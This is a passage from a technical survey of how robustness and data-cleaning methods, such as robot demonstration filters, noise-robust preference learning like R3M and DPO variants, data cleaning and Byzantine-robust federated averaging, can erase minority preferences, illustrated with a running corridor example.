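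On Square, the main training method had a 79.7% success rate with the full data. Keeping the shortest half of the demonstrations gave 76.5%, which was better than a random half (70.7%) but no better than keeping everything. The best filtered result was 82.4%, from keeping 75% of the demonstrations based on the spectral power of the hand's velocity. The uncertainty range for the difference between this result and the full data runs from a loss of about one point to a gain of six, so a modest benefit remains possible.

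Part of the disagreement with earlier claims comes from how researchers measure success. Xu and colleagues first reported the best of several checkpoints, as some published work does, and keeping only the shortest 75% of demonstrations appeared to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested the final checkpoint over more attempts, success was 80.5% with the full data and 79.5% with the filtered data.

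This does not refute Sojib and colleagues, whose large gains came from Layman2, which Xu and colleagues did not test. On Robomimic, both teams found small differences. Novices' recordings may contain so many long, fumbling attempts that almost any filter on duration would help. Sojib and colleagues did not compare their trained robots with robots trained on random halves of the data, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the score itself.

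Keeping the most varied recordings did not help either. When 25% of the recordings were kept, one score that favors unusual paths cut success on Square to 41.7%, below all three random selections, which gave about 60 to 62%. Of the 75 recordings it kept, 51 came from the least skilled tier and two from the most skilled. Selecting the shortest recordings instead kept three from the least skilled tier and 60 from the most skilled. The unusual recordings in this data set were mostly clumsy, so rewarding difference in itself is a risky way to protect minority conventions.

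Those counts are the closest any of these studies comes to examining whose behavior a filter removes. The least skilled third of the data came from two of the six operators, so keeping only the shortest quarter nearly removed those two people from the training set. Xu and colleagues had skill labels showing that the two were less proficient, but without such labels, two slow but competent people would look the same.

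No study here compared retention by age, disability, handedness or local custom, or measured whether a filter removed one group's way of doing a task. Sojib and colleagues recruited older adults, but they filtered each participant's recordings against that person's other recordings, so the filter could remove a participant's worst attempts but not all of their data.

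## Minority preferences modelled as corrupted labels

Chatbots learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question, engineers train a reward model to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that this model scores highly. Raters make mistakes, so researchers have built versions of the procedure that tolerate wrong labels. Several of these also treat an unusual preference as a wrong label.

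### Fitting a reward to pairwise choices

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer a reward, and the probability that someone chooses answer a over answer b depends only on the difference:

P(a over b) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(a) − R(b)))]

This is the softmax rule for two options at a temperature of 1, and training fits the rewards to the recorded choices in the same way. Each comparison pulls the rewards toward the answer the person chose, with a strength equal to the probability that the current model gives to the other answer, so the rewards change a lot after an improbable choice and barely change after a probable one.

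Suppose someone shows the 100 people in the corridor two clips, one of walkers keeping right and one of walkers keeping left, and asks which is better. If everyone answers as they walked, 87 choose right and 13 choose left. The pulls balance at a reward gap of 1.90, as before, where 87 pulls of 0.13 equal 13 pulls of 0.87.

### How R3M caps the pull of a comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, introduced a method called R3M for data in which some labels are wrong. They list personal bias among the causes, along with ambiguous context and lack of training. R3M gives each comparison its own perturbation δ:

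P(chosen over rejected) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(m + δ))]

Here m is the margin, the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. A positive δ accounts for a choice that the reward alone makes unlikely. Perturbations could explain any data set if they were free, so training charges a penalty of λ|δ| for each comparison, which keeps most of them at zero. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

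1. Hold the reward fixed and set each perturbation to δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − m, 0).
2. Hold the perturbations fixed, update the reward, and return to step 1.

A comparison with a large enough margin gets no perturbation. Any other comparison gets just enough to raise the modeled probability of the person's choice to 1 − λ. The gradient of a comparison's loss with respect to the margin therefore never exceeds λ in size, however badly the comparison fits.

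With a penalty of 0.2, a choice gets no perturbation if its margin is at least ln 4, or 1.39. Starting from the ordinary fit, the 87 right choices have a margin of 1.90, so they get none. The 13 left choices have a margin of −1.90, so each gets a perturbation of 3.29. This reduces the pull of each from 0.87 to 0.2, for a total of 2.6. The gap then widens until the 87 right choices also have a total pull of 2.6, or 0.03 each.

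| | Ordinary fit | R3M, penalty 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap in favor of right | 1.90 | 3.48 |
| Predicted share choosing left | 13% | 3% |
| Pull of each left choice | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Comparisons with a perturbation | 0 | 13 |

Like the reliability weights, R3M produces a gap close to group A's own, which is about 3.8. The same penalty would still heavily underestimate a much larger minority. If 49 of the 100 people chose left, the resulting model would predict that 19% do.

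Unlike a reliability weight, a perturbation can describe a firm preference for the left. At the end of training, each left choice has a perturbation of 4.87, and the model gives that choice a probability of 80%. But each perturbation belongs to a label, not a person, and the chatbot or robot learns only from the reward. Bukharin and colleagues accept a similar tradeoff where the true reward changes abruptly. They write that R3M can treat the data there as outliers, which does not improve learning in those regions but helps overall performance.

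### Why the guarantee excludes a fixed share

Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on how far the fitted reward can be from the true one when there are finitely many rewards to learn. In simplified form,

(error in the reward gap)² ≤ (4/γ²) × (4s/n + cK/n)

There are n comparisons, of which s have a real perturbation, and K rewards to learn. The constant is c, and γ depends on how large the rewards and perturbations can be. Both terms shrink toward zero if s stays at 12 while n grows from 100 to a million, or if s grows more slowly than n, for example in proportion to the square root of n.

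A group with a fixed share of the data grows in proportion to it. Twelve people in 100 become 120 in 1,000, so 4s/n stays at 0.48. Since γ is never more than 1/4, the factor in front is at least 64, and the bound allows an error of at least about 5.5 in the reward gap. That is more than group A's whole gap, so the bound does not determine which side the true reward favors.

The guarantee is also limited by its penalty, which is 1 on the scale of the corridor calculation. No comparison's pull exceeds 1, so the cap has no effect and every fitted perturbation is zero. The guarantee therefore describes the ordinary fit, and does not show that the smaller penalties used in the experiments recover the true reward better.

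Other guarantees allow a fixed share of wrong labels, but they do not help group B. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies labels that flip at random. With enough data and preferences that are easy to tell apart, the model's error on the true preferences stays near zero for flip rates up to almost one half. In the corridor, 13% left choices look exactly like 13% random flips, so a model that always prefers right would have near-zero error by this measure. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that the answer most people choose has the higher true reward.

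Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that collects comparisons as it acts, while an adversary flips up to C of them. Their bound on the learner's total loss has a term proportional to C, so if a fixed share of comparisons is flipped, the bound on average loss does not fall to zero with more data. Their weighting method is less of a threat to a minority, however. The learner gives less weight to comparisons it is still uncertain about, but it sets each weight before it sees the answer, so a rater loses no influence by disagreeing with the majority.

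### What newer methods do with the 13 labels

Most of the newer methods build on direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more probable it has become since training began, then applies the Bradley-Terry formula to those scores. The newer methods fall into a few families, and *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them.

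Label smoothing assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong. Conservative DPO (cDPO) mixes a little of the opposite label into each one, which makes the model less confident. The related method rDPO instead tries to undo the assumed flips, which makes the model more confident. Filtering trains a model once, drops the comparisons with small or negative margins, and trains again, much as trimming drops examples with high losses. Reweighting keeps every comparison but gives those suspected of being mislabelled less influence. Capping, as in R3M, limits the influence of any one comparison. The symmetric losses of Nishimori and colleagues also limit it, and some of them give the worst-fitting comparisons almost no influence.

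DPO-PRO, the method Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) propose in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, trains against the least favorable vote split within a set distance of the recorded one. This penalizes a model for being confident when raters disagree. The method needs several votes or a graded score for each comparison. With a single yes-or-no label, it reduces to ordinary DPO.

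Applying each method's loss to the reward gap in the corridor gives these results:

| Method | Assumed setting | Reward gap | Predicted share choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-PRO | distance of 0.1 | 1.17 | 24% |
| Label smoothing, cDPO | 10% wrong labels | 1.36 | 20% |
| Ordinary fit | none | 1.90 | 13% |
| Flip correction, rDPO | 10% wrong labels | 3.25 | 4% |
| R3M | penalty of 0.2 | 3.48 | 3% |
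| Filtering | drop negative margins | no limit | 0% |
| Symmetric (sigmoid) loss | none | no limit | 0% |

DPO-PRO and cDPO overstate the minority, while the four methods in the lower rows shrink or erase it. All seven methods rank right above left, so a system that picks the higher reward would behave the same under all of them. Avoiding that would take a different approach, such as fitting several rewards, rather than a better noise model.

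Several recent methods estimate a separate error rate for each comparison. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, predict the chance that a label is flipped from the answers' length, the language model's uncertainty about them and the size of the margin. If the estimate exceeds one half, training reverses the label. This method cannot single out the left choices in the corridor, because the features are the same whichever answer the person picks.

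*PORT* works on tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In theory, a token should get less weight if its label is likely to be wrong and it strongly affects the model. Since nobody knows which labels are wrong, the method takes it as a sign of noise when the model assigns a much higher probability to a token in the rejected answer than to its counterpart in the chosen answer. A rater who prefers an uncommon style would often produce that pattern.

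Some of these papers describe minority preferences as noise. Kim and colleagues list human subjectivity among the sources of noise. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always favors one language model's answers regardless of quality, a habit that may well be an error. In *CleanRM*, the clearest case, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare a reply that offers practical help with one that offers empathy. They say that both are appropriate and that neither criterion always wins, but they count raters who prefer empathy as departing from the "true preference" for practical help. Their method calibrates its error rates on a small set of verified labels, so the people who verify them decide which reply is the true preference.

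### The noise in the tests

The tests mostly use noise that researchers add. Im and Li study two kinds, random flips and labels that become less certain as two answers approach a tie, and *PORT* adopts both. Kim and colleagues also simulate flipped labels. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reduces the weight of comparisons with large gaps, and tests this on random flips and on length-based flips that create a bias toward shorter answers. The length-based flips are closer to a minority taste because they follow a rule, but the rule depends on the answer rather than the rater, and the researchers treat a preference for short answers as wrong by design.

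The R3M tests on simulated robots used three kinds of noise: uncertain labels, labels from raters who gave more weight to the last part of a recording, and flipped labels on the clearest comparisons. R3M beat the ordinary fit in 26 of 27 combinations of robot task, noise type and noise level, though the results varied considerably between runs. None of the tests included groups of raters with stable, opposing preferences.

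### Real errors and gains on unaltered data

The errors these methods target do exist. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same item more than once. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100. Another gave 47 points and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt. A third rated the harm of two requests to disable a reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, though the requests differed only in wording. No minority convention explains such inconsistent ratings. Wrong labels can also make a model worse, and Xu, Ye and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 10% more flipped labels can lower a model's win rate by 30%.

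R3M also helped on data that nobody had altered. Bukharin and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on human comparisons of dialogues and summaries. Claude 3 Sonnet then compared its answers with those of a version that had not been trained on comparisons.

| Task | Labels R3M perturbed | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, margin filter | Win rate, R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 1.2% | 59.9% | 55.1% | 64.1% |
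| Summaries | 10.8% | 57.7% | 62.6% | 62.1% |

The gains of more than four points over DPO are encouraging, but with 800 test prompts per task, each gain is a little under two standard errors if the samples are independent. Claude 3 also agreed less often with the labels that R3M had perturbed. This suggests that the perturbed labels include errors, but Claude would also agree with them less often if its preferences were closer to the majority's. One judge's ratings cannot show whether some users were worse off.

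Researchers also disagree on how much noise there is. R3M perturbed 1.2% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue data. Im and Li cite estimates of more than 25% for the same data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used Cleanlab, a tool for finding suspect labels, which flagged 125,334 of 321,600 comparisons, or 39%. That paper also acknowledges that preference data rest on subjective evaluation. The share of labels treated as noise depends heavily on the method and its settings. In the corridor, R3M perturbs all 13 left choices at any penalty below 0.87 and none above it.

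### Whose ratings the filters remove

No study appears to have measured whether margin filters, or perturbations like those of R3M, affect the labels of particular groups of raters more often. The closest evidence comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who removed raters whose own ratings were inconsistent. They used PluriHarms, in which about 100 people rated the harm of prompts from 0 to 100. For each rater, they divided the variance of the ratings within a harm theme by the variance expected if those ratings were grouped at random.

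Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, so the filter also removed a more permissive point of view. The permissive raters may still have had stable views, because the measure compares ratings of different prompts on the same theme, and someone who carefully separates mild cases from severe ones could score as inconsistent.

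Race, gender, age, education, income and politics explained little or none of the differences in consistency among 97 raters, which goes against the worry that minority raters' labels would be treated as noise. The inconsistency ratio was 0.044 higher for women, against a baseline of about 0.87, but this was not significant at the 5% level. Ghafouri and colleagues say they cannot rule out small effects. The finding also does not carry over to R3M or margin filters, because they test fit, and a rater who consistently prefers what few others prefer would fail that test.

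Majority voting sometimes overrides particular groups. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modeled the safety judgments of each demographic group and found that most groups judged some content unsafe that the majority had labeled safe. The gaps are sometimes small. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found that raters' agreement with the combined labels did not differ significantly between moderates (0.42), conservatives (0.40) and liberals (0.38). According to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), the same study also found that the combined labels agreed disproportionately with white raters.

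Quality checks can have a similar effect before training begins. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data annotation, argues that standard agreement scores give projects an incentive to drop divergent raters or labels. Reward models are then trained on data that lacks some minority judgments, and no perturbation or weight records their removal.

Disagreement with the majority can also be a reason to keep a label. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) starts with a general reward model and the comparisons of a known minority group. It drops the comparisons where the group's choice matches the model's, because they give no information specific to the group, and trains a separate model on the rest. For group B, this method would keep the 11 left choices and drop the slip. But it would also keep any slip that disagreed with the general model, and it works only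 if someone has recorded which raters belong to the group.

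## What data cleaning and robust averaging did to groups in real datasets

Nobody seems to have measured whose ratings a margin filter removes, but researchers have measured something similar for tables of personal records, models that hospitals train together, and web text. The results are more mixed than the corridor example suggests.

### Cleaning tables of personal records

In 2024, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues cleaned five public datasets with standard tools for *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*. Roh and colleagues had flipped labels on purpose to test trimming, but these datasets contained only their original errors. Two hold census records with people's incomes, two hold credit records, and one holds medical measurements of 70,000 patients. In each, Guha and colleagues compared the effects of cleaning on a privileged and a disadvantaged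 group, defined by sex, race or age.

The researchers looked for missing values, outliers and wrong labels, using Cleanlab to find the wrong labels. This is the tool that flagged 39% of the comparisons in one set of preference data. Their repairs kept everyone in the data. They filled in the blanks, flipped the suspect labels, and replaced outlying numbers with the column's mean, median or most common value. If a census table listed someone as working 90 hours a week, the repair might change the figure to 40, and that person would no longer look unusual. The diffusion method for robot demonstrations similarly rewrites unusual actions.

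Disadvantaged groups had more missing values in four of six comparisons when groups were defined by a single attribute, and in two of three when they were defined by a combination, such as white men and Black women. Outliers followed no consistent pattern, and which group had more of them often depended on the detection rule. The label-error detector usually flagged a larger share of the privileged group. Guha and colleagues conclude that they don't have enough evidence that data errors in general correlate with group membership.

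This goes against the worry that cleaning singles out minorities, though nobody knows which flagged records were wrong. Guha and colleagues suspect that the detectors mostly find the kinds of error that affect the majority and miss others. That would leave more errors uncorrected in a disadvantaged group's data, but it would not harm a minority convention, which is at risk only when a detector flags too much.

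They then trained 26,400 models on cleaned and uncleaned data and compared two gaps between the groups. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, which matters to a bank deciding whom to lend to. Recall is the share of people with a good outcome whom the model identifies, which matters to the applicants. For groups defined by one attribute, cleaning changed the gaps as follows:

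| Repair | Gap | Wider | No significant change | Narrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values (108 configurations) | precision | 22% | 47% | 31% |
| Missing values | recall | 37% | 48% | 15% |
| Outliers (189 configurations) | precision | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Outliers | recall | 49% | 48% | 4% |
| Label errors (21 configurations) | precision | 48% | 19% | 33% |
| Label errors | recall | 5% | 14% | 81% |

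When comparisons of combined groups are included, outlier repair had no significant effect on fairness in 58% of cases, harmed it in 32% and improved it in 10%. It also lowered accuracy in 48% of configurations and raised it in 22%. Many of the replaced values were therefore probably informative.

Label repair is the closest of the three to trimming and to R3M, because it acts on outcomes to which a model assigns low probability. It raised accuracy in 62% of configurations. It narrowed the recall gap in 17 of 21 comparisons but widened the precision gap in 10 of them. Guha and colleagues did not flip labels in the test data, so altered test labels cannot explain the gains. These 21 comparisons are the smallest of the three sets.

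### Why the detection rule matters

Guha and colleagues found that the harm from repairing outliers depended on how they detected them. Repairs harmed fairness in 25% of cases when they flagged values more than three standard deviations from the mean, and in 33% when they used an isolation forest. The figure was 50% when they took the range that holds the middle half of the values and flagged any value that fell outside it by more than 1.5 times its width. They think this last rule wrongly flagged a large share of the records.

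The two rules also disagree about the corridor. Suppose again that 87 people stepped 40 cm to the right and 13 stepped 40 cm to the left. The middle-half rule flags all 13 people who went left, because the middle half of the values all equal 40 cm and the range has no width. The standard-deviation rule flags none of them. The mean is 29.6 cm and the standard deviation is 26.9 cm, so the people who went left are 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, within the limit of three. With this pattern of steps, the standard-deviation rule keeps any minority that makes up at least 10% of the people and flags any smaller one. Real steps vary more, but the middle-half rule is still strict when the majority's steps are close together.

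After a rule flags the 13, replacing their values with the median records them all as having gone right. Guha and colleagues applied the same outlier repair to their test data. If the task were to predict the side, a test set cleaned this way would completely hide the loss of group B.

One of their results on missing values suggests a gentler repair. In categorical columns, filling blanks with a constant that marks the value as missing improved fairness in 27 cases, compared with 22 for other ways of filling them. In one census dataset, occupation is blank for people under 18 because the question does not apply to them. A model can learn from the marker that these people differ, whereas filling in the most common occupation would hide the difference.

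For 37 of 40 combinations of dataset, error type and fairness measure, at least one cleaning technique did not make fairness worse. To find it, an analyst has to measure fairness, which requires group labels.

### When a group's labels are consistently wrong

In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) added label errors to 15 tabular datasets, so they knew which labels were wrong, and tested 22 models on them. Random noise flips every label with the same probability. Their "biased noise" flips labels within one subgroup, mostly in one direction. In a dataset on high blood pressure, for example, it mainly changes "yes" to "no" for poor people, who make up 24.9% of the records, to imitate diagnoses missed through lack of health care.

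Random noise did little harm to many models, and a gradient-boosting model designed for robustness lost only a little performance when 40% of labels were wrong. Biased noise did more damage. At 7% noise, one neural network's AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, fell by 4.4% on average. On unemployment data with 30% biased noise, another network's performance appeared stable while the gap in its precision between groups grew by 700%.

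A subgroup with consistently false labels can look as if it follows a convention, just as the technicians trained by one bad instructor can. A method that preserved every consistent minority pattern would therefore also preserve the missed diagnoses. Jackson and colleagues studied how models respond to such errors, so their results do not show whether an outlier-robust filter would remove them.

### Robust averaging in federated learning

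Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with its owners. Each hospital or phone improves a copy of the model on its own records and sends back an update, a list of changes to the model's numbers. A server averages the updates and sends out the new model. Because one faulty participant can move an average any distance, engineers have replaced averaging with rules that resist outliers:

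- The coordinate-wise median is the ordinary median, taken separately for each number in the updates.
- The trimmed mean also treats each number separately and cuts *a* values from each end, where *a* is how many faulty participants the designer expects.
- Krum picks the single update that lies closest to its nearest neighbors and ignores all the others.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.
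- Centered clipping keeps every update but shortens those that lie far from a reference point.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, use a definition that the first four rules meet ("Byzantine" is the field's word for faulty or malicious participants). A rule tolerates *a* faulty participants out of *n* if there is a constant κ such that, for every set S of n − a participants,

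(output − mean of S)² ≤ κ × variance within S

The server doesn't know which participants are sound, so the condition has to hold for every set that might be the sound one.

Suppose the phones of the 100 people in the corridor report how far their owners stepped aside, and the designer wants to tolerate 13 faulty phones. One possible S is the 87 people who went right. Their variance is zero, so the output must be exactly 40 cm. Any rule that meets the definition must therefore ignore the 13 people who went left. If the designer expects only 12 faulty phones, the definition no longer requires this, although the trimmed mean would still return 38.9 cm.

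Chen and colleagues prove that κ cannot be smaller than a/(n − f − a), where n is the number of participants, a is the number expected to be faulty and f is the number actually faulty. With 100 participants, 13 expected to be faulty and none actually faulty, the limit is 13/87, or 0.15. The corridor example reaches this limit exactly, because the output is 10.4 cm from the true average of 29.6 cm and 10.4² is 13/87 of the variance. Expecting too few faulty participants can make the result arbitrarily bad, so a cautious designer will guess high, which harms honest participants who are unusual.

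### Losing rare data without an attack

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, tested robust averaging with 20 participants, all honest. They used images of handwritten digits and made each successive digit rarer. When every participant held a similar mix of digits, plain averaging and the robust rules all reached about 98% accuracy. When different participants held different digits, plain averaging stayed at 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.4%. The researchers explain that these less accurate models had learned only the two or three most common digits. Their accuracy still stayed above 80%, presumably because those digits made up most of the test images.

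In a second experiment, the robust rules did worse than plain averaging even under attack. The attackers, five of the 25 participants, copied the updates of one honest participant, so no filter could distinguish them from an honest source. When each participant held different data, Krum reached 37% accuracy and the coordinate-wise median 64%, compared with 93% for plain averaging. The copies made that one participant's data look more typical and everyone else's less typical.

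Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, constructed a smaller case in which six participants learn the logical OR function, which returns 1 if either of two inputs is 1. Only the sixth has examples in which the first input is 0 and the second is 1. Krum and the trimmed mean both rejected its updates as suspicious, and accuracy on its data fell from 100% to 50%. Rance and Svoboda argue that no detector that sees only the updates can accept this participant and still reject every attack, because the same update would be an attack in a different task. The effect was much weaker on census records, where the accuracy gap between common and uncommon data grew by about two points under the trimmed mean and half a point under Krum.

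*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites a finding by Touat and colleagues that standard robust rules can filter out honest participants with statistically rare data, which affects minority groups in particular. *On the Hidden Costs of Fairness in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) tested six robust methods on three image datasets. Even without an attack, all six produced worse group fairness than weighted averaging, to varying degrees.

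### Which hospitals the rules discounted

Most of these experiments split standard datasets artificially. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) used three medical datasets that keep the real divisions between institutions: heart disease at four hospitals, breast cancer survival in six regions and skin lesions at six centers. The audit took 54,214 training runs. Malkani cites Touat and Bouchenak (2023), who had observed demographic unfairness under robust averaging on tabular data, but knew of no earlier work that had made each hospital the attacker in turn.

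Malkani measured each institution's influence on the shared model, where 1 means an equal share. The table shows the least influential institution when the server used the coordinate-wise median and no institution was faulty.

| Data | Least influential | Its share of the data | Its influence | Score, plain averaging | Score, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Switzerland | 6% | 0.49 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
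| Breast cancer | US South | 18% | 0.64 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| Skin lesions | Center 0 | 53% | 0.48 | 49.6 | 44.3 |

The heart disease scores are accuracy, the breast cancer scores are the percentage of patient pairs whose order of survival the model predicts correctly, and the skin lesion scores are accuracy averaged over the diagnoses.

The smallest hospital lost influence in the heart data, but in the other two datasets the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centered clipping tended to discount the larger institutions. In all three, the institutions whose updates lay farthest from the consensus generally had the least influence. The rules gave each institution one vote regardless of size, so a center with more than half of the images in the skin data counted as one unusual participant among six.

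Dividing the data differently among participants can therefore reverse which group loses. Suppose all 88 members of group A work in one building and the 12 members of group B work in two others. If each building sends one update, the median of the three is "left", which discards the majority's convention.

Groups that lost influence did not always get less accurate predictions. On the heart data, the lowest accuracy at any hospital rose from 66.6% under plain averaging to 69.8% under the median. Accuracy for Switzerland's patients was therefore at least 69.8% under the median, although its test set contained only 16 people. On the skin data, the geometric median raised accuracy for the smallest center's patients from 76.6% to 91.3%, while average accuracy over all images fell.

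Krum gave the most extreme results. On the breast cancer data, it often selected Canada, which had 40 training patients, and never the South, and the score fell from 82.0 to 69.0. On the skin data, the score fell from 49.6 to 23.2. Krum cannot be used on the heart data because it needs at least five participants to tolerate one faulty one. Centered clipping lowered the score little, if at all, on each of the three datasets, and it improved the heart result by 2.5 points.

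Weighting each institution by its number of patients, the obvious remedy, gave Center 0 complete control in the skin data. A weighted median returns the value at which half the total weight has accumulated, and Center 0 holds 53.4% of the weight. Center 1's accuracy on its own patients was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under weighted averaging. The other five centers would have lost at most 0.7 points by leaving the collaboration. Under other rules, an institution that stayed out did up to 34 points worse on the heart data and 42 on the skin data, which indicates how much an excluded participant can lose.

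The robust rules did protect against one malicious institution on the breast cancer and skin data. On average over attacks and attackers, plain averaging lost 8.8 points on the breast cancer data, while the robust rules lost 1.5 to 2.9. On the skin data, plain averaging lost 9.4 points and the robust rules lost 2.2 to 5.5. On the heart data, the robust rules were hardly better than plain averaging. One subtle attack there kept its updates within the normal range of the honest ones. It did not harm the worst-served hospital under plain averaging, but that hospital lost 9.5 points under the median.

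The study covers only three collaborations of four to six institutions and uses simple models. The breast cancer test data include only 32 deaths, four of them in the South, so the results for individual regions are unreliable.

### Filters for web text

Companies that train language models on web pages first remove text they consider low in quality or harmful. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues examined an early example, the blocklist for C4, a large collection of web text. The list disproportionately removed African American Language, according to *Data Caricatures* (2025). That study found that many newer open collections also underrepresent and misrepresent the dialect. To look for a cause, it compared how 16 newer filters, which use models to score language, toxicity or quality, rated texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English.

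*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) shows that a quality filter can remove a lot of text and still leave most of the harmful text in. It reproduced a common method in which a classifier learns to tell documents from a trusted source apart from random web pages. With OpenWebText as the only trusted source, the filter removed 45% of all sentences but only 30.7% of those that other filters had classified as harmful, fewer than deleting the same number of sentences at random would have removed. The filter measured similarity to a reference set, and harmful text can resemble that set as closely as harmless text does.

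In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters for training data and three guardrails, which block a finished model's outputs. They tested these systems on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin, and annotated 500 of the sentences by hand. The systems' decisions were strongly associated with words typical of blocklists. The systems often missed private information and explicit hate speech, but significantly over-flagged sentences that mention transgender people, women and Central Americans. Filters can therefore remove text about these groups from the training data, and guardrails can then block such text in the model's outputs.

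Stranisci and colleagues measured text about these groups, which other people may have written. Removing that text changes what a model learns about the groups, but it doesn't discard a convention. Removing African American Language does, because it affects whether the model learns its speakers' way of writing.

### When the right answer depends on the group

Most of these studies assume one right answer for everyone. In the tables, each person has a recorded income, credit rating or diagnosis, and fairness means predicting it equally well for each group. Guha and colleagues hid attributes such as age and sex from the classifiers. This is reasonable when the same rule should apply to everybody, but it would prevent a classifier from learning a separate rule for each group. Their finding that outliers rarely track sex, race or age is weak evidence that detectors would not flag minority conventions,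 because groups that follow different conventions differ by definition in the behavior that the detector examines. The result about detection rules carries over better, because the middle-half rule works the same way whatever the numbers describe.

The mechanism seen in federated learning also applies to the corridor, but without the benefit of including everyone. One model can recognize all ten digits, so the digit experiment had a solution that suited all participants, and plain averaging found it. In the corridor, plain averaging keeps group B's data but returns a step that suits neither group. To serve both, the model would need some information about whom it is facing.

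Of these cases, written dialect is the closest to a convention, because another way of writing would have worked as well. The loss is also easier to avoid than in the corridor case, because a few sentences usually show which dialect a person is writing in. One language model can therefore learn several dialects and continue each in its own style, provided that the filter leaves enough text in each.

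## Corrections that use group membership

Text usually shows which dialect its writer uses, but the corridor camera captures nothing that separates group A from group B. If somebody has recorded each person's group, a designer can trim outliers within each group instead of across the pooled data.

### Trimming inside each group

Group-wise trimming fits a separate model to each group and drops the choices that model predicts worst. In the corridor, dropping three records this way removed only the three slips, whereas pooled trimming dropped 13 records and removed only two of them.

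The designer still has to decide how much to drop from each group. Dropping 3% of each group would remove 2.6 records from A and 0.4 from B, which round to three and zero, so B's slip would remain. Using the same probability cutoff for both groups works better. Dropping every choice with a probability below 10% under its own group's model removes all three slips.

The ranking also has to come from the group's own model. If the designer keeps the pooled model and only sets a quota for each group, the quota for B removes a left pass and keeps B's slip, because the pooled model predicts the slip better than anything else B did.

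This problem affects the FairOD detector, one of the closest published relatives of group-wise trimming. In simulated data, *FairOD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2020) found that outlier detectors gave a group higher outlier scores as its share of the data shrank. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) explains that such results can occur because what a detector treats as mainstream tends to follow the majority's behavior. The FairOD detector aims to flag the same share of every group. Flagging people at random could also produce equal shares, so it tries to keep the order in which an ordinary detector ranked the members of each group. Shekhar and colleagues state that this assumes the ordinary ranking is accurate within groups, but in the corridor it is not. Flagging 13% of each group would remove two left passes from B instead of 11, but B's slip would survive.

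### The algorithm of Roh and colleagues

Roh and colleagues, who found that trimming widened the gap between genders in some tests and narrowed it in others, also designed a correction. They keep a single model and change which examples it learns from. They first sort the examples into sets by group and label, such as women recorded as reoffending. After 100 ordinary passes over the data, each further pass works like this:

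1. Compute every example's loss under the current model and sort the examples from lowest to highest.
2. Go down the list and select each example unless it would break a limit. One limit is the total number of examples, as in plain trimming. The others cap each group's share of the selected examples that have the same label.
3. Train on the selected examples. A set that fell short of its cap gets extra weight, so that it counts as if it had filled the cap.
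4. Among examples with the same label, compare the groups' average losses. Raise the cap slightly for the group with the higher loss, lower it for the other, and return to step 1.

The weight in step 3 is

weight = cap × (selected examples with this label) / (selected examples in this set)

Step 2 uses a quick approximation because finding the best selection would take too long. The problem is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within several limits. Roh and colleagues have no proof that the whole procedure converges, though they had no trouble with convergence in their experiments. They also assume that the designer knows what share of the labels is correct.

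They tested the algorithm on the same data as plain trimming, again with 10% of the training labels flipped, and again measured equalized odds disparity, where zero is best.

| Data | Labels flipped | Disparity, trimming alone | Disparity, corrected | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | any group | .145 | .044 | .503 | .521 |
| COMPAS | one group | .573 | .084 | .513 | .545 |
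| Synthetic | any group | .424 | .064 | .665 | .727 |
| Synthetic | one group | .315 | .040 | .600 | .726 |
| AdultCensus | any group | .087 | .029 | .746 | .771 |
| AdultCensus | one group | .144 | .047 | .748 | .761 |

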